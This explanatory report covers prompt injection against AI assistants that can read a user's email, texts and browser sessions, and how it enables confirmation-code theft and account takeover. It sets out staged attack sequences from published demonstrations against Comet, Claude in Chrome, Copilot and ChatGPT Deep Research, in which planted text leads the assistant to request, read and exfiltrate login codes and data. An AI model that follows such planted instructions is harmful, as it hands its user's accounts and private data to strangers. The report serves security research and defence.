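# Confirmation codes and account takeover when AI assistants act on a user's email, SMS and phone

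## Confirmation codes, account recovery and what an AI assistant can reach

A confirmation code is a short one-time password that a service sends by SMS, email or app to check that the person signing in controls that channel. Services use these codes to verify new accounts, to add a second check after a password, and to let people back in when they forget it. The method assumes that only the owner of an account reads the owner's messages, an assumption that has weakened now that AI assistants read many people's inboxes and phones. These assistants are language models connected to tools that let them read a user's data and take actions as well as answer questions. An outsider who can steer such an assistant may obtain a code without direct access to the phone or inbox. The code is often enough for account takeover, which means gaining control of another person's account and often locking the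 owner out.

### How codes, magic links and password resets work

Lei, Nan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Insecurity of SMS One-Time Password Messages against Local Attackers*, describe how texted codes work in apps that identify users by phone number. The app sends the number to the company's server, which generates a code and texts it to that number. The user types the code into the app, or the app reads it from the message automatically, and the app returns it to the server. If the codes match, the server issues a token that keeps the app signed in, without checking who read the message. When the team checked the 100 most popular communication apps on Google Play in May 2020, 24 accepted a texted code as the only proof of identity.

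A magic link is a one-time web link, sent by email, that signs in whoever opens it, without a code to type. Auth0, a company that sells sign-in software, compares it to an emailed code in its documentation, *Passwordless Authentication with Magic Links*. Some services also text private links, which can keep working for a long time. Danish, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *The Tragedy of Convenience*, collected 33 million messages from public websites that display texts sent to shared, disposable numbers. At 177 services, anyone with a texted link could see private data such as financial details or national ID numbers, and at six of those services the link gave access to the account itself. The researchers deliberately opened the links at least a year after they were sent, to find long-lived ones, so their count does not show what share of all links expire promptly.

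Account recovery is how a service lets someone back into an account without the password. The *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that writes security advice for web developers, describes the usual form. The user enters a username or email address on a "forgot password" page. The service generates a random token tied to that account, then emails a link containing it or texts a PIN of 6 to 12 digits. Whoever opens the link or enters the PIN can set a new password. OWASP advises that each token work only once and expire after a suitable period.

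Anyone can start account recovery for anyone else's account, because the process is meant for people who have no working credential to show. Rao and Sonkeri (2025), in *Lost & Found*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, call recovery insecure by design because the service can neither verify that a request is genuine nor detect whether someone else controls the inbox. They tested 22 popular websites and found at least one weakness in every one. The faults they describe include recovery tokens that stay valid for a week and sites that leave existing sessions open after a reset. Some sites let the person recovering the account skip setting a new password. The owner's old password then still works, so the owner has little reason to notice an intruder.

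### Why one inbox opens many accounts

For *The 2FA Illusion* (2025), Wang, Arora and Reiter manually tested sign-in and password reset at 50 major websites between August and October 2024. At 49 of the sites, a single factor could be enough to get in. Access to the owner's email opened an account directly at 16.3 percent of these 49 sites, or at 89.8 percent (44 sites) when password resets were included. Access to texted codes alone was enough at 63.3 percent.

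Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof besides the password, should prevent this. Often it does not, and a little logic shows why. Let X stand for access to the account, P for the password and S for a texted code. A site that demands both has the rule

X ⇐ P ∧ S

which reads "password and texted code together give access". Suppose the same site also lets a user reset the password with a texted code, so that P ⇐ S. Putting S in place of P in the first rule leaves X ⇐ S. The texted code supplies both factors. Wang and colleagues found that 12 of the 33 sites offering two-factor authentication (36.4 percent) collapsed to one factor in this way. A text message alone was enough at nine sites and email alone at six, with some overlap. An attacker able to use everything on the owner's phone, email included, could get into accounts at all 33.

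*Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examined 239 busy websites and found that 92.5 percent used email to reset passwords. At 81.1 percent, access to the inbox was enough to take over an account. The gap came partly from sites that block abnormal sign-ins and partly from sites where the attacker would also need a username. The study covered only prominent sites at one point in time, and it left out checks on a visitor's device or location, which do stop some attackers.

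Official guidance is stricter about signing in than about recovery. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the digital identity standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), forbids sending sign-in codes by email and classes the telephone network as "restricted", a label it gives no other method. But NIST lets services send recovery codes by email or text if they notify the account owner afterwards. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the inbox can delete this notice before the owner sees it.

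### Why attackers steal codes and do not guess them

A six-digit code has a million possible values, so five different guesses succeed 5 times in a million. If the service then cancels the code and sends another, the attacker faces the same odds again and would need about 139,000 such rounds for an even chance of getting into one account. NIST caps consecutive failures at 100, even when new codes are sent, which limits the attacker's chance of success to 1 in 10,000. NIST also requires that a sign-in code expire within ten minutes and work only once.

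Guessing still works where a service allows unlimited attempts. Danish and colleagues found four services that allowed this while protecting private links with something as weak as a ZIP code or date of birth. Against a properly built system, though, reading the code is far easier than guessing it, because a stolen code works the first time, however many digits it has.

Criminals had several ways of getting confirmation codes before AI assistants existed. A live phishing page copies a real site and passes on whatever the victim types. When the real site sends a code, the victim enters it on the fake page and the attacker submits it within moments. This works because, as NIST explains, typing a code does not tie it to the session the user thinks they are signing in to. A caller who claims to work for a bank can also start a sign-in and ask the victim to read out the code. In a SIM swap, the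 attacker persuades a phone company to issue a SIM card for the victim's number, so the victim's texts arrive on the attacker's phone.

Malware that reads SMS is the closest precedent for the attacks on assistants. In the attack Lei and colleagues describe, the attacker requests a code for the victim's number, and a malicious app on the victim's phone reads the message and sends the code to the attacker, who enters it. The theft takes seconds, and codes typically last minutes. Because the victim must have installed the app and the attacker must know the phone number, the researchers expected targeted attacks more than mass campaigns. Phone makers responded by narrowing access. iOS does not let third-party apps read texts, Google restricted the relevant permissions from January 2019, and Android now hides codes from many apps. Some banks are also moving away from texted codes.

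Passkeys replace the confirmation code with a sign-in key that is held on a device and tied to one website. At sign-in, the site sends a random challenge, and the device signs it with the key for that site's domain name. A look-alike site has a different domain name, so the device has no key for it. The user has no code to read out over the phone, and a SIM swap doesn't give an attacker the key. NIST therefore considers the standard behind passkeys resistant to phishing, but not any code that a user types in.

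The weakness of passkeys lies in the other sign-in and recovery methods that sites keep alongside them. Wang and colleagues found no site that relied on passkeys alone. Rao and Sonkeri also criticize account recovery, which still runs over email and SMS although sign-in has moved to fingerprints and passkeys. An owner can have a passkey and still lose the account to someone who uses an emailed reset link.

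### What assistants can reach

An assistant can reach these messages by several routes, and the route determines which codes it can see. One route is a connector, an authorisation that lets the assistant use an outside account such as Gmail or Outlook. The user grants it once, and it usually lasts until someone withdraws it. A mailbox connector typically covers the whole mailbox, including reset links and sign-in codes. Depending on the permissions, the assistant may also be able to send or delete mail.

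A browser assistant may not need a connector to reach the user's accounts. It works in a browser where the user is already signed in to webmail, the bank and other sites, and it can open those pages as the user would. The password or passkey that protected the sign-in offers no protection once the session is open.

On a phone, an assistant with access to notifications can read the preview of each incoming message, whichever app received it, so one permission can expose codes from both SMS and email. With screen control, the assistant views the display and taps and types for the user, so it can potentially reach any app the user can open, including authenticator apps, whose codes are never sent as messages. Apps that require a fingerprint or PIN can still stop it. Otherwise, it is in much the same position as the attacker in the study by Wang and colleagues who had use of the whole phone.

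This wide access makes an assistant useful, but it would be less risky if the assistant followed instructions only from its user.

### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that an assistant will read, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. The content may be an email, a web page, a shared document or a calendar entry. The user does nothing wrong and may have asked only for a summary.

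The cause is how a language model receives its input. Software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and outside text, such as an email, into one sequence of tokens (word fragments). The model then produces a continuation, which may be an answer or a command to a tool. Developers can put labels around the email to mark it as untrusted, but the labels are more tokens in the same sequence. Whether the model respects them depends on what it learned in training, because no separate mechanism inside the model enforces the boundary.

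The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but language models have no equivalent defense. Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, wrote that despite many attempts, nobody had shown a convincing way for a model to tell trusted instructions from untrusted content.

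Training and filters lower the success rate, but an attacker can try again with different wording. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, mentions products advertised as catching 95 percent of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. If each attempt independently had a 5 percent chance of getting through, five attempts would succeed about 23 percent of the time, compared with 5 times in a million for five guesses at the code itself. Real attempts are not independent, and 95 percent is a sales figure that may be too high or too low for any given system, but no plausible correction would close a gap of more than four orders of magnitude.

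### Three conditions for data theft, and the password-reset email

Willison's test for when this becomes dangerous is whether an assistant combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to send data out. An attacker can steal data through an assistant that has all three. Sending an email is one way out, and loading an image from a web address is a less obvious one, because the address can contain the stolen text. When researchers reported attacks of this type, vendors mostly blocked the particular route used to send the data out and left the model as easy to manipulate as before. Willison has continued to apply the test to new products, and his 2026 posts on the subject include one on ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI announced on 9 July.

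A mailbox can meet all three conditions by itself. It holds private data, anyone can put text into it, and it can send messages. Willison's example is an email with instructions for the assistant to forward password resets to an outside address and delete the originals.

Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design, takes up that example in *Agentic Email* (2026). He had heard of people, some of them senior and powerful, who let an agent read all their mail and answer some of it unsupervised. He worries that, because so many password resets pass through email, an attacker could tell the agent its owner had forgotten a password, intercept the reset and take the account. This argument is stronger than a general warning about private mail because the attacker isn't limited to what the inbox already contains and can trigger the reset message by filling in a public web form.

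Fowler describes reducing the risk by giving the agent read-only access to mail and no internet connection, and having it write proposed replies to a plain-text file for a person to review. The file is plain text because formatted text can hide instructions. With these limits, the agent can't send codes to an attacker, though it can still read them and put something misleading in a draft. Fowler accepts that such an agent is far less capable than one that handles email by itself. Writing in February 2026, he knew of no major breach caused by email agents and acknowledged that he might be alarmist.

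### The five stages of an attack

Attacks on assistants extend the malware sequence that Lei and colleagues described, with the assistant in place of the malicious app. Five things generally have to happen, though the first two can come in either order.

1. **The attacker gets text in front of the assistant.** An email or a comment on a public page may be enough. The attacker installs nothing on the victim's device.
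2. **Someone triggers a code.** The attacker can request a reset with little more than the victim's email address. Alternatively, the planted text can have the assistant make the request, as in a demonstration against Perplexity's Comet browser that Willison discusses.
3. **The assistant reads the code.** It uses access that the user has already granted, so the reading looks like normal work.
4. **The code gets out.** This takes an exfiltration channel, meaning any route by which data can leave the assistant for an outsider, such as a sent message, a posted comment or a requested web address.
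5. **The attacker signs in before the code expires.** With a ten-minute code, the attacker depends on the assistant reading the planted text at the right moment. That is a real obstacle if the assistant runs only when its user asks for something. It shrinks if the assistant checks mail continuously or triggers the code itself, and it nearly disappears at a site whose reset links last a week.

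## Comet and Claude in Chrome: browser assistants that gave away login codes

A browser assistant can go through most of these stages by itself, because it reads strangers' pages and the user's webmail in the same session. In August 2025 the browser maker Brave showed that a Reddit comment could make Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, post its user's login code in public. In August 2026 the security company Zenity showed that a single email could make Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, hand over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts. Brave and Zenity staged these attacks themselves, and neither reported victims among the public.

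### How a Reddit comment obtained a login code

Perplexity released Comet in July 2025, at first only to paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity's AI-powered Comet browser leaves users vulnerable to phishing scams*. Its assistant can summarize the page on screen, open other pages, fill in forms and post replies. Brave was building similar abilities into its own assistant, Leo, and examined Comet for comparison.

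The Comet demonstration that Willison discussed comes from Chaikin and Sahib of Brave (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*. They found that when a user asked for a summary, Comet passed part of the page to the language model without separating the page's text from the user's request. To exploit this, they put instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. The user opened the Reddit post and clicked the button for a summary. The assistant then did the following, with no further action from the user:

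1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there.
2. It started a sign-in to Perplexity with that address, so Perplexity emailed a confirmation code.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and read the code.
4. It replied to the Reddit comment with the address and the code.

Anyone watching the thread could then sign in to the user's Perplexity account.

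The attacker in this demonstration starts out knowing nothing about the victim. Unlike the SMS malware that Lei and colleagues studied, the attack needs neither an app on the victim's phone nor the victim's number. The Reddit comment works on any Comet user who asks for a summary, and the assistant looks up the user's email address and requests a fresh code. The attacker still has to see the reply before the code expires, and the method is clumsy because the reply appears publicly under the victim's name.

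Brave demonstrated the takeover of only one account, at Perplexity, but wrote that such an attack could also reach bank accounts, company systems and cloud storage. The attack would need little change to work on services that accept an emailed code or reset link, because the assistant would read the message in Gmail in the same way. *The 2FA Illusion* showed that such services are common. An account at a bank that requires a second proof from outside the browser would be harder to take over.

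Guardio, another security company, also tested Comet. Tom's Hardware reports that the assistant bought a fake Apple Watch from a website that most people would have recognized as a likely scam. It also followed the link in an obvious phishing email and asked the user for bank credentials. Guardio argued that the person who might have noticed something wrong no longer sees the suspicious page. That applies to Brave's demonstration too, where the user saw a Reddit post and a request for a summary.

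### Perplexity's fixes and Brave's retests

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and introduced a first fix, which Brave found incomplete when it tested again on 28 July. On 11 August Brave gave a week's notice that it would publish. Its test on 13 August suggested that Perplexity had patched the flaw, and Brave published on 20 August. Brave then ran more tests, added a note to its post saying that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack, and reported the problem again.

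Perplexity's head of communications disagreed. "This vulnerability is fixed," the company said in a statement quoted by PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, adding that it had worked directly with Brave on the repair. The two positions may be compatible, because Perplexity was talking about one vulnerability and Brave about a type of attack, which can succeed by another route after one is closed. Brave did not publish what still worked after the patch, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the original attack remained.

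Later findings support the broader reading. Comet lets users submit screenshots of pages, and Willison recounts that Brave showed the model would follow instructions in an image even when the text was too faint for a person to see. In March 2026, Zenity demonstrated a different attack on Comet, in which a calendar invitation led the assistant to the user's local files and an unlocked password manager. The attacker took everything stored in the password manager and locked the user out. Perplexity then blocked access to the file system, but Zenity got around the block twice, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*.

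Brave competes with Perplexity for browser users and used its post to promote the security of its own products, which is a reason to treat its broader claims about severity with care. There is little doubt about the flaw itself, which Perplexity acknowledged and began to fix within two days. The claim that the final patch was incomplete has weaker support, because Brave is its only source.

### How one email opened three accounts

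Anthropic announced its own browser assistant six days after Brave's post. The extension, now called Claude in Chrome, began as a pilot with 1,000 subscribers, and Anthropic said it still had to fix vulnerabilities in the extension before a general release. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) credited the company for spending most of its announcement on the security risks. Two days earlier he had written that he expected the whole concept of such an extension to be "fatally flawed". In November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan, citing improved defenses against prompt injection. Zenity sent its first report the next month.

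The attack in Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* starts with an email that looks like a friendly invitation to coffee but contains hidden instructions. The victim doesn't have to open it. When they ask Claude to summarize their latest emails, Claude reads this one with the rest. The instructions lead Claude to run the attacker's program in the victim's browser, where the victim is already signed in to Gmail and other services. Claude then delivers the summary, and the victim sees no sign that anything else happened.

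The account takeovers follow four stages:

1. **Trigger a reset.** The attacker starts a sign-in or password reset at the target service, using the victim's email address.
2. **Watch the inbox.** The program in the victim's browser checks Gmail until the service's message arrives.
3. **Relay the code.** The program extracts the code or link and passes it on.
4. **Sign in.** The attacker uses it to open a session on the victim's account.

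Of the three targets, Slack emailed a sign-in code, X a password-reset code, and Claude.ai a magic link. These differences didn't protect the victim, because all three messages went to the same inbox. In the Slack case, the attacker used a second copy of Claude to fill in the sign-in form.

The Claude.ai account was probably the most valuable of the three. It held the user's past conversations, uploaded files and any connectors the user had set up, such as Google Drive, Gmail and Calendar. An attacker who got in would have a second way into the connected accounts that didn't depend on the victim's browser.

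Zenity also used the program to copy the inbox and share every file in the victim's Google Drive with the attacker. Changing the password and signing out all sessions, which are most of the cleanup after an ordinary account takeover, would not undo the sharing. The victim would also have to notice the unfamiliar name on the files and remove it. The attack worked even when Claude was set to ask the user for approval before acting.

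Comet's assistant carried out every step of Brave's attack itself, and it might have refused or made a mistake at any of them. Zenity's attacker had to mislead the model only at the start, and ordinary software carried out the remaining steps. Timing was also much less of a problem, because a program that keeps checking the inbox can collect the code as soon as it arrives. Zenity Labs adds that the instructions could have been in a web page, an advertisement or a shared document instead of an email.

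### How Anthropic responded

Zenity sent Anthropic two reports through HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for companies. The first, dated 27 December 2025, explained how hidden instructions could make the extension run code on any site. It ended on 27 January 2026 with the status "informative", which on HackerOne means a report is useful but does not require a fix. The second, dated 12 January 2026, covered account takeover. HackerOne closed it the next day as a duplicate of the first. On 27 January, Anthropic told Zenity the report was not eligible for its disclosure program.

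The second report described much more serious consequences than the first. Because it was treated as a duplicate, account theft got no separate assessment, at least in the record Zenity published. In August 2026 Zenity Labs wrote that the vulnerabilities "persist to this day", and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also described them as unpatched.

Anthropic handled another flaw in the same extension differently. Researchers at the security company Koi reported in late December 2025 that a malicious website could silently feed prompts to Claude. The extension had not properly checked where messages came from, and Anthropic patched it within weeks, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*. Koi had found a coding mistake that a programmer could correct, whereas Zenity's attack combined features that Anthropic had built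 on purpose: reading email, running code in pages and using the owner's logins.

Other companies faced the same difficulty. Zenity's research covered five products, including Google's Gemini in Chrome, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge and OpenAI's browser ChatGPT Atlas. Notebookcheck reports that some vendors issued patches and others called the behavior intended. OpenAI acknowledged the findings about Atlas in January 2026, but SecurityWeek thought the problem would be hard to patch because the attack relied on the browser's core ability to read a page and act on other sites. OpenAI was due to close Atlas anyway on 9 August, days after Zenity's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

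Anthropic has since added general safeguards, described in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. It trains its models on a growing collection of attacks. Detectors screen web content for likely injections and warn the model. A separate classifier compares each action Claude is about to take with the user's request and blocks actions that do not fit. Anthropic reports that almost no attacks now succeed in its own tests.

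The classifier is the most relevant of these to Zenity's attack, since a request to summarize email gives no reason to run a stranger's program. Whether it would have stopped the attack depends on how well it can recognize what an action will do. Anthropic does not mention Zenity's findings or report a test of this attack. The extension's side panel also now runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office tasks, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. Because of these changes, Zenity's results may not hold for the current version.

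Like Brave, Zenity had something to gain from publicity. It sells security for AI agents, and CTech, an Israeli business news site, noted that Zenity had announced $125 million in new funding the week of the disclosure. Its evidence is also a little weaker than Brave's, because no vendor fix confirms the Claude attack. But Zenity published a detailed account, and neither of the two closures amounts to a denial that the attack worked.

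### The two attacks compared

| | Comet (2025) | Claude in Chrome (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **What the user did** | Asked for a summary of a Reddit post | Asked for a summary of recent emails |
| **What the attacker took** | An email address and a login code, enough for one Perplexity account | Slack, X and Claude accounts, the contents of Gmail, and access to every file in Google Drive |
| **How the data left** | In a public reply on Reddit | Directly from the browser to the attacker's server |
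| **What the vendor fixed** | Two rounds of patches, the second still incomplete according to Brave | No specific fix by the time of publication; general safeguards described separately |

Both users asked for a summary, one of the first things people try with a browser assistant. That wasn't careless, and advice to avoid suspicious links would not have helped them. Discussing the Claude pilot in 2025, Willison doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about these risks.

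The two attacks sent data out in different ways, so they call for different defenses. A rule against posting without approval could have stopped the Comet attack at its last step, but it would not have stopped Zenity's program, which sent the data in the background. Both attacks depended on a stranger's text reaching an assistant that could also open the user's mail. Browsers have long had a rule meant to keep one website from accessing another's data, but it did not stop either attack.

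### Why the same-origin policy gave no protection

The same-origin policy stops a program on one website from reading data that belongs to another. Without it, any page a person visited could quietly read their webmail in the next tab. The browser identifies each page by its origin, which has three parts:

origin = (scheme, host name, port)

The scheme is the type of connection, such as the encrypted "https", and the port is a number that identifies a service on the host computer. Two pages have the same origin only if all three parts match. When a script on page *k* tries to read data from page *s*, the browser allows it only if

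origin(*k*) = origin(*s*)

A script on Reddit that asks for the contents of Gmail fails this test, because the host names differ.

The policy restricts scripts but not users. A user can copy a sentence from an email and paste it into a Reddit comment, and the browser allows this because the user presumably meant to do it. An assistant moves between sites with the user's logins, as the user does, but it may be following a stranger's instructions, as a malicious script would.

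In the Comet attack, the assistant opened Gmail as a user would, and the login code became part of its interaction history, the running record of what it has seen and done. It then went back to Reddit and typed the code into a reply. The browser handled these as two ordinary visits. No script on Reddit requested data from Gmail, so there was no cross-site request to block. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the planted text to a script that runs on the assistant instead of the page.

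Zenity's attack got around the policy in another way. Claude in Chrome could run code on whatever page it was working in, so the attacker's program ran with the access of the victim's own session. The browser allows a program running inside Gmail to read mail because its origin matches Gmail's. "This is not a bug we can patch away," said Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, as quoted by Notebookcheck. Notebookcheck's own explanation is that these assistants reason over content from different sites in one session.

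Wang, Chen and colleagues measured how often an assistant carries data between sites in this way. They built imitation websites, had the assistant handle private information on one, then sent the assistant to a second site with planted instructions to reveal that information. They counted a run as a leak only if the assistant wrote out exactly the data the attacker wanted. Comet leaked private data from an email page to an imitation Reddit page in 4 of 9 runs across three underlying models. When the second site was an online form written entirely by the attacker, it leaked the data in all 9 runs.

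Nine runs are too few for a precise rate, and the test was easier for the attacker than Brave's demonstration because the assistant already had the data in its history and did not need to fetch it. In comparison runs where the second site contained no planted text, the assistants leaked nothing. Another test had no attacker and covered only the open-source browser BrowserOS. One site's page appeared inside a frame on another's, and the user asked for a summary of everything visible. The assistant leaked data in every run.

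Wang, Chen and colleagues tested five detectors for the planted text, and none had both a low rate of missed attacks and a low rate of false alarms. BrowseSafe, which Perplexity developed for browser assistants, missed between 41 and 64 percent of the contaminated pages, depending on the site imitated, and wrongly flagged between 7 and 39 percent of clean ones. Others missed almost no contaminated pages but wrongly flagged up to nearly half of the clean ones.

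### Restoring the separation between sites

Two approaches try to restore some of the protection that the same-origin policy used to provide. One still lets the assistant move between the user's sites but checks the data it takes from one to another. The other denies the assistant access to the user's logins.

SOPGuard, which Wang, Chen and colleagues built into BrowserOS, takes the first approach. It uses data-flow tracking, which labels each piece of data with its origin and checks the label before the data goes anywhere. When the assistant reads an email, SOPGuard labels the text with the mail site's origin, and anything the assistant later writes based on that text also carries that label. Before the assistant types into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin. If any of them differ, it stops and prompts the user.

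Deciding which earlier data a new piece of text came from is the difficult part. Suppose a user reads some email and then has the assistant comment on a software project. If every item in the history counted as a source, SOPGuard would raise an alarm about the email even when the comment had nothing to do with it. A user who sees many such alarms will probably start approving them without looking. SOPGuard therefore uses the language model to identify the sources. Answers from the two stronger models tested closely matched those of human annotators, scoring at least 0.955 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, even with data from ten different origins.

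In the benchmark, SOPGuard reduced the leaks to zero. Tasks took about 2 to 6 percent longer, and the assistant completed about as many as before. This type of check would have interrupted Brave's attack, because the assistant was about to type a code from Gmail into Reddit. It is less suited to Zenity's attack, because SOPGuard examines what the assistant types into pages, and Zenity's data left through a program running in the browser. To catch that, the tracking would have to cover code that the assistant runs. SOPGuard also leaves the final decision to the user, who may approve the wrong request.

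Brave had recommended the second approach in 2025, arguing that browsers should isolate assistants from ordinary browsing and asking why an assistant needed access to email to summarize a Reddit discussion. In late August 2026, about three weeks after Zenity's disclosure, Anthropic introduced a product along these lines. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes a built-in browser in which Claude never sees the tabs, bookmarks or passwords of the user's own browser. If the built-in browser isn't signed in to Gmail, a hidden instruction on a web page cannot make Claude open the inbox through it. Constantin (2026), in *Claude now has its own browser*, notes a drawback of this design, which is that it suits fetching public information better than acting on the user's behalf.

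The protection lasts only while the built-in browser has none of the user's logins, and when it first opens, it offers to import saved logins from the user's usual browser. According to one version of Anthropic's help page, banking, email and single sign-on sites are unchecked by default. According to another version, which is probably later because it lists more browsers, every site is selected by default, with banking and email sites labeled and listed first. Under that default, a user who accepts the import without changing the selection gives Claude a signed-in inbox again, and the login carries over to later sessions. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can turn the import off.

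Anthropic still recommends the Chrome extension for work on a page the user already has open. The extension uses the user's existing logins, and in its safety guide Anthropic calls prompt injection the biggest risk to AI tools that use a browser.

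## Microsoft Copilot: codes sent out inside web addresses

In the Comet demonstration, the login code left the browser in a public Reddit reply, which the victim might have noticed. Sending a code inside a web address can leave much less trace. To load a page or an image, a browser or assistant sends the full address to the server that hosts it, and servers commonly log the addresses they receive. An attacker who gets an assistant to request an address on the attacker's server that ends in a confirmation code can read the code in the server's log.

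Researchers have repeatedly shown that data can be sent out of Microsoft Copilot inside web addresses. The consumer version can read a connected mailbox, and the workplace version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, can search an employee's email, files, calendar and chats. In June 2026 the security companies Varonis and ERNW published, one day apart, two attacks that could take codes from a user's email. Two attacks from 2025 had used the same general method to take other data.

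### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

In January 2025, Aim Security found EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how the attack worked. The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. The employee did not have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material and followed the instructions. Copilot could not send email, so it put confidential data into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the data out.

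Microsoft had safeguards at each point. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but it did not flag this email. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The last safeguard was a content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load a page's images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was. That service would fetch outside addresses on request, so the attacker used it as a relay. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and found no evidence that criminals had used it.

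*ShadowLeak*, from another security company, Radware, showed that the data could leave without passing through the user's browser. It describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour gathering material for a report and can read Gmail through a connector. A planted email led Deep Research to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and open a web address that contained them. Early versions of the attack failed because ChatGPT refused or left the data out, but the final version worked every time in repeated tests.

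The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the employer's network monitoring could not detect it. OpenAI already restricted which images ChatGPT could display, but Radware found no comparable limit on the pages Deep Research could open. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

### A Booking.com code in a subject line

ERNW, a German company, reached Copilot through the Firefox browser. Firefox has a sidebar where the user can open a chatbot such as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral's Le Chat or Copilot, according to the security news site CyberInsider. When the user clicks a button to summarize a page, Firefox writes a prompt that includes some of the page's text and its title, which is set by whoever runs the page. Firefox then submits the prompt to the chatbot as if the user had typed it.

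ERNW found the weakness in October 2025 and disclosed it on 16 June 2026 on its blog, Insinuator. The demonstration in Insinuator's *Vulnerability Disclosure* had four stages:

1. The user opened the attacker's page and asked for a summary.
2. Firefox passed the title, which contained the attacker's instructions, to Copilot.
3. Copilot searched the user's connected mail for the latest Booking.com code and found it in a subject line.
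4. Copilot requested an address on a server ERNW controlled, with the code at the end.

Chatbot makers screen web pages and emails for injections, but they generally trust what the user types. Users are allowed to do unwise things, such as sending their own data to a website. Firefox included a stranger's text in the prompt as if the user had typed it, and ERNW points out that any application that builds prompts this way has the same problem.

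The free version of Copilot that ERNW tested returned only the subject, sender and time of each email. That limit would protect most private correspondence and, normally, password-reset links, which are in the body of the message. But some services put the code in the subject line, which lets people read it without opening the email. An attacker can get those codes from the subject alone, and can use the sender and time to tell which account a code is for and whether it is recent enough to use.

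ERNW retrieved a code that was already in the inbox but did not go on to take over an account. To do that, an attacker would also have to know the visitor's email address, request a code for it, and have the visitor ask for a summary before the code expired.

Mozilla now limits the length of the title that Firefox passes on. ERNW thinks this makes a successful attack very unlikely but leaves the cause in place, since Firefox still puts outside text into the user's prompt. A separate public bug report, Mozilla's *are Firefox AI summaries vulnerable to prompt injection?*, records a related change: Firefox 148 strips out imitation markers that a page could use to pass off its text as part of the browser's own prompt. One commenter warned that this "does not solve prompt injection" and suggested running summaries outside the user's logged-in session. The developer replied that the patch would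 do so, but the description of the final change mentions only the removal of the markers.

ERNW's timeline includes discussions between Mozilla and Microsoft but no change to Copilot. When ERNW published its findings, an unrelated bug had broken the summary button for Copilot, so ERNW could not check whether the attack still worked there.

### SearchLeak and CoSnitch: one click on a Microsoft link

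The attack in Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) needed no planted email or web page, only a link, which the attacker could send by email or chat. It worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot in these stages:

1. **The victim clicks.** The link leads to Copilot's search page on a genuine Microsoft site, so phishing filters do not block it.
2. **Copilot searches the mail.** The link contains search text, which Copilot follows as an instruction. It finds an email and puts the subject line into the address of an image.
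3. **The browser loads the image.** Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished its answer. The browser loaded the image while Copilot was still writing.
4. **Bing delivers the data.** The content security policy allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search then fetched an address on the attacker's server, with the subject line inside it.

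As in ERNW's attack, the attacker's text arrived in the place reserved for the user's request. Varonis illustrates the result with a log entry in which the subject line contains a security code. It says the attack could also have exposed message contents, reset links, meeting details and files. It also says the attack enables account takeover, but its post does not demonstrate one. To time a targeted attack, the attacker could have requested a code before sending the link, though the victim would still have had to click within minutes.

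Microsoft's advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), is dated 4 June, eleven days before Varonis's post. It says that Microsoft had fully fixed the flaw, that customers did not need to do anything and that nobody had exploited it. Microsoft rated the flaw critical but gave it only 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. The score reflects a serious loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, which is reasonable for Copilot alone, but it leaves out what an attacker could do at another company with a stolen code.

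In August, Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) described another one-click attack, on the consumer version of Copilot with Gmail connected. As in ERNW's demonstration, the data left when Copilot fetched a web page. Copilot read whole messages, including one that contained a password, so the restriction to subject lines in ERNW's demonstration evidently did not apply to every account or mail service. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fix on 18 August 2026.

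### How vendors close the channels

Vendors have most often responded to such attacks by blocking the ways data can be sent out. Microsoft (2025) explains in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* that, unlike a classifier, a fixed rule in ordinary software, such as a refusal to load outside images, works however badly the attacker has misled the model. Microsoft therefore assumes that some injections will get through and tries to block the harm they could do.

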